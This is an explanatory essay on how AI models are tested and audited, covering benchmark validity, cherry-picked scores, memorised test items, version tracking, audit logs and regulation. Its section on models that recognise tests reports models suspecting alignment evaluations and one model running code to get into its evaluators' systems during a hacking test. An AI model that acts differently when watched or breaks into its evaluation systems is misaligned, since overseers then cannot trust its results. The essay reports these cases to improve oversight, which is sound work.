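The best argument for compulsory testing is that a developer that suspects its model is dangerous has more reason to avoid voluntary tests than one that expects a good result. Even a careful company may feel unable to wait for testing if its competitors won't, and a rule that applied to all of them would remove that pressure. The public would also suffer much of the harm from a serious accident, so there is a good case for letting a public representative examine the model first. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra shows that developers sometimes hold back without being forced to, but it is weak evidence of what a company close to bankruptcy would do.

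Opponents can reply that the tests are not good enough to decide whether a model should be released. Zero Energy shows the difficulty. A regulator that saw 12 successful attacks with safeguards off would still need to know whether the safeguards worked, how many real companies were vulnerable, and whether the model would help defenders more than criminals. The regulator could not answer these questions from a score. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and an official pass could make buyers less careful.

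Compulsory testing would create other problems. An agency with $10 million a year could become a bottleneck, and delay does harm if a model would help companies fix their software before attackers find the flaws. A government could use a veto to punish a company it disliked or to control what a chatbot says about politics, as China's does. Testing before release would also miss models that companies use only internally, such as the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

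In *Trust but Verify*, which discusses California's AI law, Singer and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues favour letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies gather evidence and check the companies' claims.

Governments could require access to models without requiring approval for their release. Developers of the most capable models would have to give a public tester 30 days with each major new model before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. Officials could extend the delay only if they found a danger listed in the law, such as the ability to attack well-defended networks combined with safeguards that testers could easily get round. Otherwise, the developer could go ahead after 30 days, even if testing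 was unfinished. The tester would also have to publish which version it examined and under what conditions, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Developers could no longer refuse an outside test, though the test would not show that a model was good, and the tester would need far more money than the American centre has now.

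## Why a recorded score does not settle quality

Suppose the hospital's vendor has the best possible evidence for its 94 per cent score: model files signed by the vendor, a log timestamped by an outside service, and a mathematical proof that this model got this score on this test. The hospital can be sure of the score, but it still doesn't know whether the summariser is any good.

### What the test measures

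The hospital wants the summaries to help doctors treat patients correctly, but the benchmark only counts how many facts from a list appear in each one. A summary could get full marks even if it included a drug the patient never took, or mentioned an allergy in the middle of a long paragraph where a busy doctor might miss it.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every benchmark paper had a weakness in at least one area.

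| What the paper provided | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| a definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2 per cent |
| evidence that it measures this | 53.4 per cent |
| uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 per cent |
| complete real-world tasks | under 10 per cent |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. People understand "harmlessness", for example, in many ways. The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it does not predict how the model would do with larger numbers. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing a summariser on tidy notes from a teaching collection when its own doctors write in abbreviations.

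The review covers only what the papers reported, so a benchmark may be sound even if its paper contains no argument for its soundness. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist journals, which probably include many medical ones.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning did agree with each other, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks of knowledge, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities.

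The results for safety were worse. Benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly. For many pairs, models that ranked high on one benchmark ranked no better than others on the second, or even somewhat lower. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a model with a good score on one bias test would do well on another. The benchmarks are not necessarily badly made, since "bias" may cover several unrelated faults.

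BBQ, a widely used bias test, may mostly measure reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new models, so a vendor could honestly announce progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

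### The best of many tries

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a formula turns the votes into scores. A few companies could test many versions there and publish only the score they liked best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

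A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a vendor trains ten versions of a model that are all equally good, and each would get 80 per cent of an endless supply of questions right. On a test with 500 questions, chance moves each score up or down by a typical amount called the standard error:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

If each version's luck is independent, the best of ten will on average score 1.54 standard errors above the true figure:

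80 + 1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 82.8 per cent

The vendor can sign this score, log it and prove it, and anyone who repeats the test on the same questions will get the same result. But the winning version should score about 80 on 500 new questions.

The gain is usually smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured how closely scores moved together in a family of fine-tuned models, on a scale where 0 means chance affects each score independently and 1 means it affects them all identically. They got 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the source of chance, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects as the source. In the example, the first figure would lower the expected best score from 82.8 to about 82.0 per cent, and the second would lower it to about 80.8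 per cent.

A complete log of the runs would expose the selection. The hospital would see ten scores with an average of about 80 and would know what to expect from the winner, which nobody could work out from the winning score alone. This is a strength of records, but it depends on the vendor logging every run, which a hash chain cannot guarantee. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to enforce full reporting by permanently publishing the score of every model a company submits, including private versions.

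The researchers also submitted the same model to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so the gap was probably luck, but a company that could choose which score to publish would pick the higher one. The paper discloses that several members of the team had submitted their own models to the leaderboard for Cohere, a smaller competitor of Meta and Google.

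Even without hidden versions, a small difference in rank often doesn't show that one model is better. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on another leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to rule out chance. A wide lead is more informative, and at least one that they examined remained under every assumption they tried about hidden versions.

Vendors normally choose between versions during development, and they need a test to do so. The simple remedy is to choose the version using one set of questions and report its score on a different set.

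### Questions the model has seen

A model can also get a high score because it has memorized the answers. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers, though none of these had been in the prompt.

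The worst case was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. It reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with the official solutions. In one it copied a spelling mistake, "examble". Qin and colleagues recalculated each model's scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first of the four models to last. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions without remembering them, so a fair score probably lies between the two figures.

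Newer models show subtler signs of knowing a benchmark's hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents, asks for a piece of music in four parts but does not specify how high or low each voice may go. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges, which appear only in the hidden tests. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in nine of 63 tasks, compared with one of 63 for its predecessor. An AI judge counted these cases, so some may be mistaken.

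Changing the questions is another way to look for memorisation. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time, but only 68.0 per cent on versions with altered requirements or starting code. Some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals, but a buyer whose work never exactly matches the benchmark should probably give more weight to the lower figure.

A developer can also train for a test without using its questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing this data from none of the training mixture to 70 per cent raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but had little benefit on other tasks.

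It is much easier to prove that a model has seen a test than that it hasn't. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable. Even a perfect record of the training data would not settle whether the model had seen the test. An auditor with access to the data could search it for the hospital's test questions, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that removing the exact questions can leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions, any of which may reveal the answer.

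*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that difficult questions written by specialists are less likely to leak than easy ones, so the few hard questions that have not leaked provide much of the useful information in an old benchmark. A hospital can do better by testing a model on the new notes its doctors write every day. If an outside service timestamped the hash of the vendor's model in March, the vendor cannot have trained it on notes from April. The tamper-evident record therefore rules out training on the test notes, which no detection method can do, provided that the hospital tests exactly the model with that hash.

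### Models that recognise a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Institute ran the test itself. Suspecting a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves, but when the model behaves well, evaluators cannot easily tell whether it would have done so without the suspicion. Proof that the test took place would not help them find out.

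Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research laboratory Transluce, objected that random samples of ordinary use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. These samples are good for measuring common failures, like clumsy summaries. But rare dangers need staged tests, even if the model may recognise that it is being tested, because the alternative is to wait for a real attack on a power grid to find out whether a model would help.

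Models can also make a test of ability misleading by cheating. The AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's evaluation systems. If such an attempt succeeded, the model could pass without the skill the test was meant to measure. The Institute has built a monitor to find cheating, but treats the number of detected attempts as a minimum.

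This is less of a problem for the hospital than for a government testing for dangerous behaviour, because the hospital's test notes can look exactly like real ones. If it sends them through an ordinary account among the day's other work, the summariser has little evidence that they are tests.

### The tested product and the one people use

Before the American elections in November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

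Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Most voters would use the website or the app, where the same model may have different instructions and filters. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the website. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate, but readers would need separate figures for each interface to confirm this. A log with only the model's name, the questions and the score would not show which interface was used, so readers could not raise the issue.

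Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections, so the October result may accurately describe a version that is no longer available.

Leaderboards have the same problem. Singh and colleagues note that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena is not guaranteed to be the one the company sells through its API. The hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by trying the product it would buy on its own computers, with its own note templates, and having its doctors use the results.

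### Which errors, and how many

Even a valid test of the right product doesn't decide whether the product is good enough. Suppose the hospital tries two summarisers on the same 500 new notes:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 94 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Summaries that miss a drug allergy | 10 | 0 |
| Summaries with a lesser error | 20 | 45 |

Vendor A has the better score. But if a missed allergy is w times as bad as a lesser error, the total harm is 20 + 10w for Vendor A and 45 for Vendor B, so Vendor B is better whenever w is more than 2.5. Most doctors would probably put w far higher than that, since a missed allergy can kill a patient, but they have to choose the number themselves because the test results can't determine it.

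The number of notes also matters. If the hospital handles 1,000 a day, Vendor A's summariser would miss about 20 allergies a day. If doctors compare every summary with the original notes and catch nine out of ten omissions, two a day will still get through. They may catch fewer over time, because people who have read hundreds of good summaries tend to stop checking.

Vendor B's result is still consistent with up to six missed allergies a day. When a test of n cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which is 0.6 per cent for 500 notes. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 notes without a miss, which is a month's work for the whole hospital.

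Whether any of these rates is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. If the hospital's doctors miss allergies in 1 per cent of the summaries they write themselves, a summariser that misses 0.5 per cent would be an improvement. This comparison requires human results, which Bean and colleagues found for only about a third of benchmarks.

### Can experts judge better?

Experts disagree with each other, so a buyer who asks one because a score needs so much interpretation may still not get a settled answer. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers independently answer the same questions about 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, this would mean that the two reviewers gave the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. These were specialists answering fixed questions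 about published papers, so agreement on whether a model is safe enough for a hospital ward could easily be lower.

Experts also miss flaws. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that a second review of 138 of the problems, which an earlier model had often failed to solve, found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the problem never mentions, so a correct solution fails unless it happens to use that name.

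That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. OpenAI chose to examine problems that looked suspicious, so the other 362 probably contain fewer flaws. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, so a much higher score would be a reason for suspicion. OpenAI also found that every model it tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. It has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

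The second review was better organised than the first. The engineers knew where to look because the earlier model had tried each problem 64 times. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. So buyers still need experts, but those experts need a good procedure and enough time.

Auditors also need the right expertise. Chiodo argues in Krywko's article that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Few people could do every check the summariser needs. A pharmacist would know which omissions are dangerous, a statistician might notice that the vendor had reported only its best run, and an engineer could check the settings.

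#### AI systems as judges

AI judges cost little to run and do not tire, and they already do much of this work. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 per cent of benchmarks used a language model to grade at least some answers. They used one themselves, GPT-4o mini, to narrow 2,189 papers down to 522 for their review. On a sample of 50 papers, it scored 84 per cent on a measure that penalises both wrongly included and wrongly excluded papers. GPT-4o mini is a small model and now far out of date, so current models would probably do better.

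AI systems are especially useful for searches that would take people too long. To look for memorised solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. This took 1,500 conversations, and GPT-5 could change its approach over as many as 15 turns in each. Another model rated how much each answer revealed, and people then reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published.

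The main danger is that an AI judge can make the same mistake thousands of times. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with AI judges tended to rank models similarly, even when they were supposed to measure different things. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge predicted similar rankings much better than whether they had the same label. The study does not establish why. One possibility is that the judges reward a certain style of writing that some models use more than others.

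A buyer can measure a judge's errors by having people grade some of the same answers. Suppose an AI judge approves 480 of the hospital's 500 summaries. If doctors check 100 of the approved summaries and find two with a missed allergy, the hospital should expect about ten such errors among all 480. The doctors should not see the judge's grades first, or they may just agree with them.

### What software can decide

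*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* argues that developers can verify whether people are able to understand a model, which has been hard to measure, by checking that they saved the right records. In its main example, the researchers recorded the data, the cleaning steps and the final equation of a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They then rebuilt the same line in a spreadsheet.

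This works because the equation is the entire model, and anyone with a calculator can follow it. The paper acknowledges that people cannot simulate more complex models this way and suggests storing explanations of how a different input would have changed the result. For a language model with a trillion weights, even a perfect record would not let a doctor follow the calculation. A program can check that the vendor saved an explanation, but somebody still has to find out whether doctors understand it and whether it helps them notice errors.

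Software can take over much of the rest. It can calculate margins of error, rerun a test with altered questions, search for memorised answers and check whether the tested product had the same settings as the one on sale. With regular checks by people, it can also grade most of the summaries. AI systems may soon be better than most human reviewers at finding faults in a test's design, if they aren't already. Experts often disagree, and they missed many flaws in SWE-bench Verified, so a hospital would be foolish to refuse this help.

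But somebody has to decide what the summariser is for, how much worse a missed allergy is than a lesser error, and how many missed allergies are acceptable in return for the time doctors save. Better software can estimate more accurately how many patients will be harmed, but no estimate can determine how many the hospital should accept. The hospital could ask an AI system to choose the limit, and might get a sensible answer. But it would still be deciding to adopt that system's priorities, and its managers would have to justify that choice to patients, who bear most of the risk and ought to have a say.

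The hospital can use a tamper-evident record for this decision too. Before the test, it can log the intended use, the acceptable error rates, the reasons for them and who approved them. If the summariser then exceeds those rates and a manager who has already promised to buy it relaxes them, anyone who checks the record can see that the rates changed after the results came in.

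## Tying audit findings to a particular model version

New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit of its hiring software for up to a year, but the developer of the language model inside that software may change the model at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how well audit results last by having language models decide how much to invest in start-ups with the same pitch but different founder names and universities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, with identical prompts and the same dated model name, the gap was €12,966.

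An auditor who had reported a preference for elite universities would still have been right, but the figure would have been out of date. The cause of the change is unknown because the 2025 responses did not record which model had answered, and there were too few repeat runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The other three models from 2025 were even harder to check because their providers had retired two, and the third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

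Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral had promised six months for models in the study but gave three. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, though the company gave no reason.

### What a finding should name

An audit report should identify the model by the hash of its weights, with a second hash for the rest of the configuration, such as the system prompt, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and the changes that would require a new evaluation. If a condition fails, the finding is suspended until someone reviews it. They call this "live certification" and note that certificates in information security and aviation already work similarly.

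For the hospital's summariser, an auditor might write:

- examined: weights with hash a, configuration with hash c;
- finding: no missed drug allergies in a test on 3,000 new notes;
- conditions: adult wards only, and a doctor compares every summary with the notes;
- end: 30 June 2027, or earlier if either hash changes, the use changes or a patient comes to harm.

The auditor signs the report, and the vendor adds its hash to the five-entry log as entry 6.

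*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) separates three properties of audit evidence. It is authentic if it comes from the party authorised to produce it, valid if the method and result support the claim, and fresh if everything it depended on is unchanged. The auditor's signature establishes only authenticity. Comparing hashes covers most of the check for freshness, but judging validity requires someone who understands the test.

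Customers of online models usually cannot compare hashes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model customers were using was the one in its safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" but does not specify which of the dated versions available to customers produced the results. The hosting company Replicate labels every version with a hash of its contents, so the problem is not mainly technical. However, customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version on the label.

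A vendor can also keep using a finding after the auditor withdraws it. If entry 6 records the audit report and entry 10 records its withdrawal, the vendor can still show a new customer entry 6 with a valid proof that it is in the log. To learn of the withdrawal, the customer needs to see the latest entries or ask the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public website that lists recent audit conclusions and updates them when something material happens.

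### An update, a new prompt and an accident

Suppose that after the audit, the vendor fine-tunes the summariser on 20,000 more notes, then adds an instruction to keep summaries under 150 words. A month later, a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and the patient has a serious reaction.

| Entry | What the log shows at once | What needs a fresh test | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
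| 7. Fine-tuning update | the weights no longer match the audit | errors on notes that the vendor did not use in training | whether better summaries of one kind justify worse ones of another |
| 8. New system prompt | same weights, different configuration; who changed it | the same notes with the new prompt | whether short summaries still contain what doctors need |
| 9. Incident | which version and prompt were in use | whether the error recurs on this note and similar ones | the cause, and whether to suspend the product |

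After the fine-tuning update, the finding still holds for the old version but no longer covers the product on sale. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update requires auditors to revisit only those parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. The auditor can keep the definition of a missed allergy, the scoring method and the interviews about how the vendor approves releases, but needs new summaries from the new model. The auditor can also reuse the old test notes if they are not among the 20,000 notes that the vendor added. To find out, the auditor can check that the dataset the vendor hands over matches the hash in the log, then search it for the test notes.

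The prompt change is harder to assess from the log because correcting a comma would change the configuration hash as completely as the new word limit did. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends an evaluation run for every prompt change, since small differences in wording can affect behaviour. It also advises against changing the model and the prompt together. If the vendor had done both on the same day and the score had dropped, nobody would have known which change was responsible. Testing the new model with the old prompt first avoids this problem.

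In the third case, no hash changed. The audit found no missed allergies in 3,000 notes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,000. At a hospital that handles 1,000 notes a day, that could mean about one miss a day, so a single miss does not contradict the finding, though several every day would be a reason to doubt it. The investigators also need to know whether the doctor compared the summary with the notes. If doctors had stopped doing this, the hospital would have broken a condition of the audit, and the vendor's log might not show it.

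Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar case in which a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Even with a full log, the bank has to interview staff to find out why. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, lists incidents, newly discovered hazards and new kinds of user among the events after which a safety claim may no longer hold.

### Reusing earlier test results

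A vendor that updates its product every week will want software to select which tests to repeat. The software needs a list of everything that each test depends on. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, built a program that blocks a release unless every required test has valid evidence. The evidence must carry an authorised signature, concern the same files and use, and be recent enough. The program stopped eight of nine manipulations and faults, missing only a dependency that nobody had listed. A version that checked little more than signatures stopped three.

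Such omissions are fairly common. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 recorded changes from 714 public machine-learning projects. Reusing earlier results based on the projects' own lists of what each step uses avoided 83.4 per cent of the work. But after 3.3 per cent of the changes, the software would have reused a result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. Evaluation steps were the most prone to this error. When a program added the code files that each step used to the lists, the share fell to 0.4 per cent, and nearly as much work was avoided. Commercial projects' lists may be better or worse.

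In the hospital's case, the missing item might be a small script that expands doctors' abbreviations before the notes reach the model. If the vendor changed the script, both hashes in the audit report could stay the same while the summaries got worse. One safeguard is to repeat a random share of the tests that the software would skip. If the vendor repeats 10 per cent of them, the chance that every check misses an omission that matters in 20 releases is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. In the replayed projects, however, this sampling removed far fewer outdated results than completing the lists automatically.

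### Which changes need a new review

Vendors would put off even urgent security fixes if every new hash required a full audit, and many would call nearly every change minor if they could decide which ones mattered. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should require a company to be recertified.

Several proposals require more checking for larger changes. In *R-BED* (2026), each piece of evidence has a list of the components it depends on and how critical each one is. Depending on the size of the change, the vendor must either just record it, have a person confirm that the evidence still holds, or repeat the test. Abraham and Bucknall would require providers to log changes to components such as system prompts and filters, update their documentation when behaviour drifts measurably, and fully re-evaluate a model when it gains or loses substantial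 abilities or starts refusing very different requests. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and they warn that providers may tune their models to the tests the rule uses.

The United States already has a working rule for medical devices. The European Union has written one for high-risk AI systems, but it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The AI Act will then require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives examples such as extending a medical system to new patients, or letting a system make decisions it previously only advised on. Even a new version of the operating system could count if it affected compliance. The rule is awkward to apply because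 a provider may have to test a change thoroughly to find out whether it needs a new assessment.

The rule also depends on how precisely the provider described the original purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines expect a clear and unambiguous description, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Otherwise, a vendor could describe its product as "support for clinical staff" and then argue that almost any new use was covered by the original purpose.

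The FDA lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a new submission.

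Suppose the vendor sells a variant of the summariser that helps with diagnosis and counts as a medical device. Its plan might allow fine-tuning every three months, provided that each new version misses no allergies on 3,000 new notes and makes no more errors overall than the previous version. The fine-tuning update in entry 7 could go ahead as soon as it passed these tests, and a program could check from the log that it had passed. The plan would not cover using the product for children.

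The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider documented the changes in the original assessment. But for most listed uses the provider does that assessment itself, so one company can write the plan, run the tests and conclude that no outside review is needed. The FDA's rule is better here because an outsider agrees to the thresholds before anyone knows the results.

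Neither rule deals well with changes made by another company. A hospital vendor can plan its own fine-tuning, but not the provider's changes to the underlying model. Google, for example, began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026. Facchini notes that the AI Act does not appear to set a notice period for such changes, and proposes labelling every response with the version that produced it. A vendor could then stop using the new version until it had passed the tests.

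*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that American agencies that use AI should give public notice when an update changes which factors drive decisions or affects some groups differently from others. Routine adjustments would not need notice, because a full procedure for each one would halt updates.

### What each method can settle

Even when every hash matches, the methods verify different claims. In the table, a "computation proof" is either a zero-knowledge proof or a signed statement from a chip, and "AAL-2" is the second of the four assurance levels for audits.

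| Claim | Record | Computation proof | Audit | Certificate | Government test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | whether files match a logged hash; trust the signer and, for an online model, the provider | which committed model answered; trust the proof software or the chip maker | from AAL-2, whether the tested model is the one in use; trust the auditor | nothing, or which version passed a product test; trust the certifier | which version officials received; trust the developer to sell the same one |
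| History | who reported each step, and in what order; trust the authors | little so far for large models; trust the chip maker if training ran on protected hardware | whether sampled training records fit the company's account; trust the auditor and the records not sampled | whether the company has a record-keeping procedure; trust the certifier | usually nothing |
| Execution | who reported the score, and when; trust that person | that this model got this score; trust the proof software or the chip maker | whether a repeated test gives the same score; trust the auditor | nothing, or that a product test took place; trust the tester | that officials ran the test; trust the agency |
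| Validity | nothing | nothing | whether the test supports the claim; trust the auditor's expertise | whether the test follows a standard; trust the committee that wrote it | whether the test captures a danger; trust the agency's experts |
| Adequacy | who accepted which limits; trust them to have chosen well | nothing | whether the results meet the agreed criteria; trust whoever set them | whether the applicant meets the minimum; trust the committee and the certifier | whether the model crosses a danger threshold; trust the agency |

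### Whether records could replace most audits

People who expect records and proofs to replace most auditing can point out that much of an audit is repetitive. A program can test every release on the night it is finished, while an auditor may visit once a year. A program also has no incentive to please a client, unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

*Attestable Audits* describes a system in which a model is tested on a protected chip and the signed result goes into a public log. When a customer later asks the model a question on similar hardware, the answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. After an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove which model had been driving and that it had passed its audit. The prototype ran a small Llama model at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper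 expects protected graphics chips to bring the overhead down to about five times the normal cost, which a hospital could probably afford for its most dangerous uses.

The strongest reply is that somebody has to know what to test, and what needs testing can change with the model. Facchini's results for two DeepSeek models are a good example. Among the start-ups that the 2025 model funded, founders from elite universities received about €30,400 more than others. In the 2026 model this gap was only €9,400. But elite founders' advantage in getting funded at all grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An automatic test that measured only the amounts would have produced a validly signed report that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

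On this second view, records mainly save auditors time and make them harder to deceive. The investigators at OpenAI spent much of their short stay finding out how many transcripts were missing, which they could have learned from a complete log on the first morning. A company that wants to mislead an auditor also has to make its story fit entries it signed months earlier, before it knew what the auditor would ask.

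The second view is more convincing, although the first is right about a good deal. Programs could take over most of the hours of work in a routine audit, and AI systems will increasingly help choose the tests. But a company that dropped its auditors would depend on tests that no outsider had an incentive to question. Current tools are also far from able to replace auditors. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing systems rarely connect monitoring, provenance, human responsibility and evidence of compliance.

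### Privacy, trade secrets and deletion

A log detailed enough to explain an accident contains sensitive information. To investigate the missed penicillin allergy, the hospital needs the patient's notes, the summary and the name of the doctor who accepted it. If the log kept all of this for 1,000 notes a day, it would become a second archive of medical records and an attractive target for thieves. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping the full text in a separate store with stricter access. The log can also record who has looked at the full text.

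Companies also worry that competitors could learn a lot from their prompts, data sources and failed experiments. Publishing only hashes hides the contents, but if a vendor publishes one for every training run, the dates still reveal how often it trains and perhaps when a new product is coming. The vendor can avoid most of this by combining many entries under one root hash and publishing that hash on a fixed schedule.

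A more basic conflict is between deleting data and keeping records. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, and forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. But the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so a hospital can often refuse to delete the record of an accident, but it could hardly use them to keep every patient's notes for ever.

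The vendor can reduce the conflict by keeping personal data out of the chain from the start. It stores the note elsewhere and logs a hash of the note combined with a long random number, called a salt. Without the salt, nobody can identify the note by hashing likely guesses, as they could if the vendor had hashed a patient number alone. To delete the note, the vendor erases both the note and the salt. The hash stays in the log, so the chain still passes every check. Whether the hash still counts as personal data may depend on whether anybody has kept a copy of what was erased.

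After the deletion, an auditor can no longer check what the entry referred to. If the note was part of the fine-tuning data, the vendor can no longer supply the original dataset, and nobody can repeat the training run exactly. The model may also have memorised parts of the note. Removing them may require retraining the model without the note, which produces new weights with a new hash, so the audit finding lapses again.
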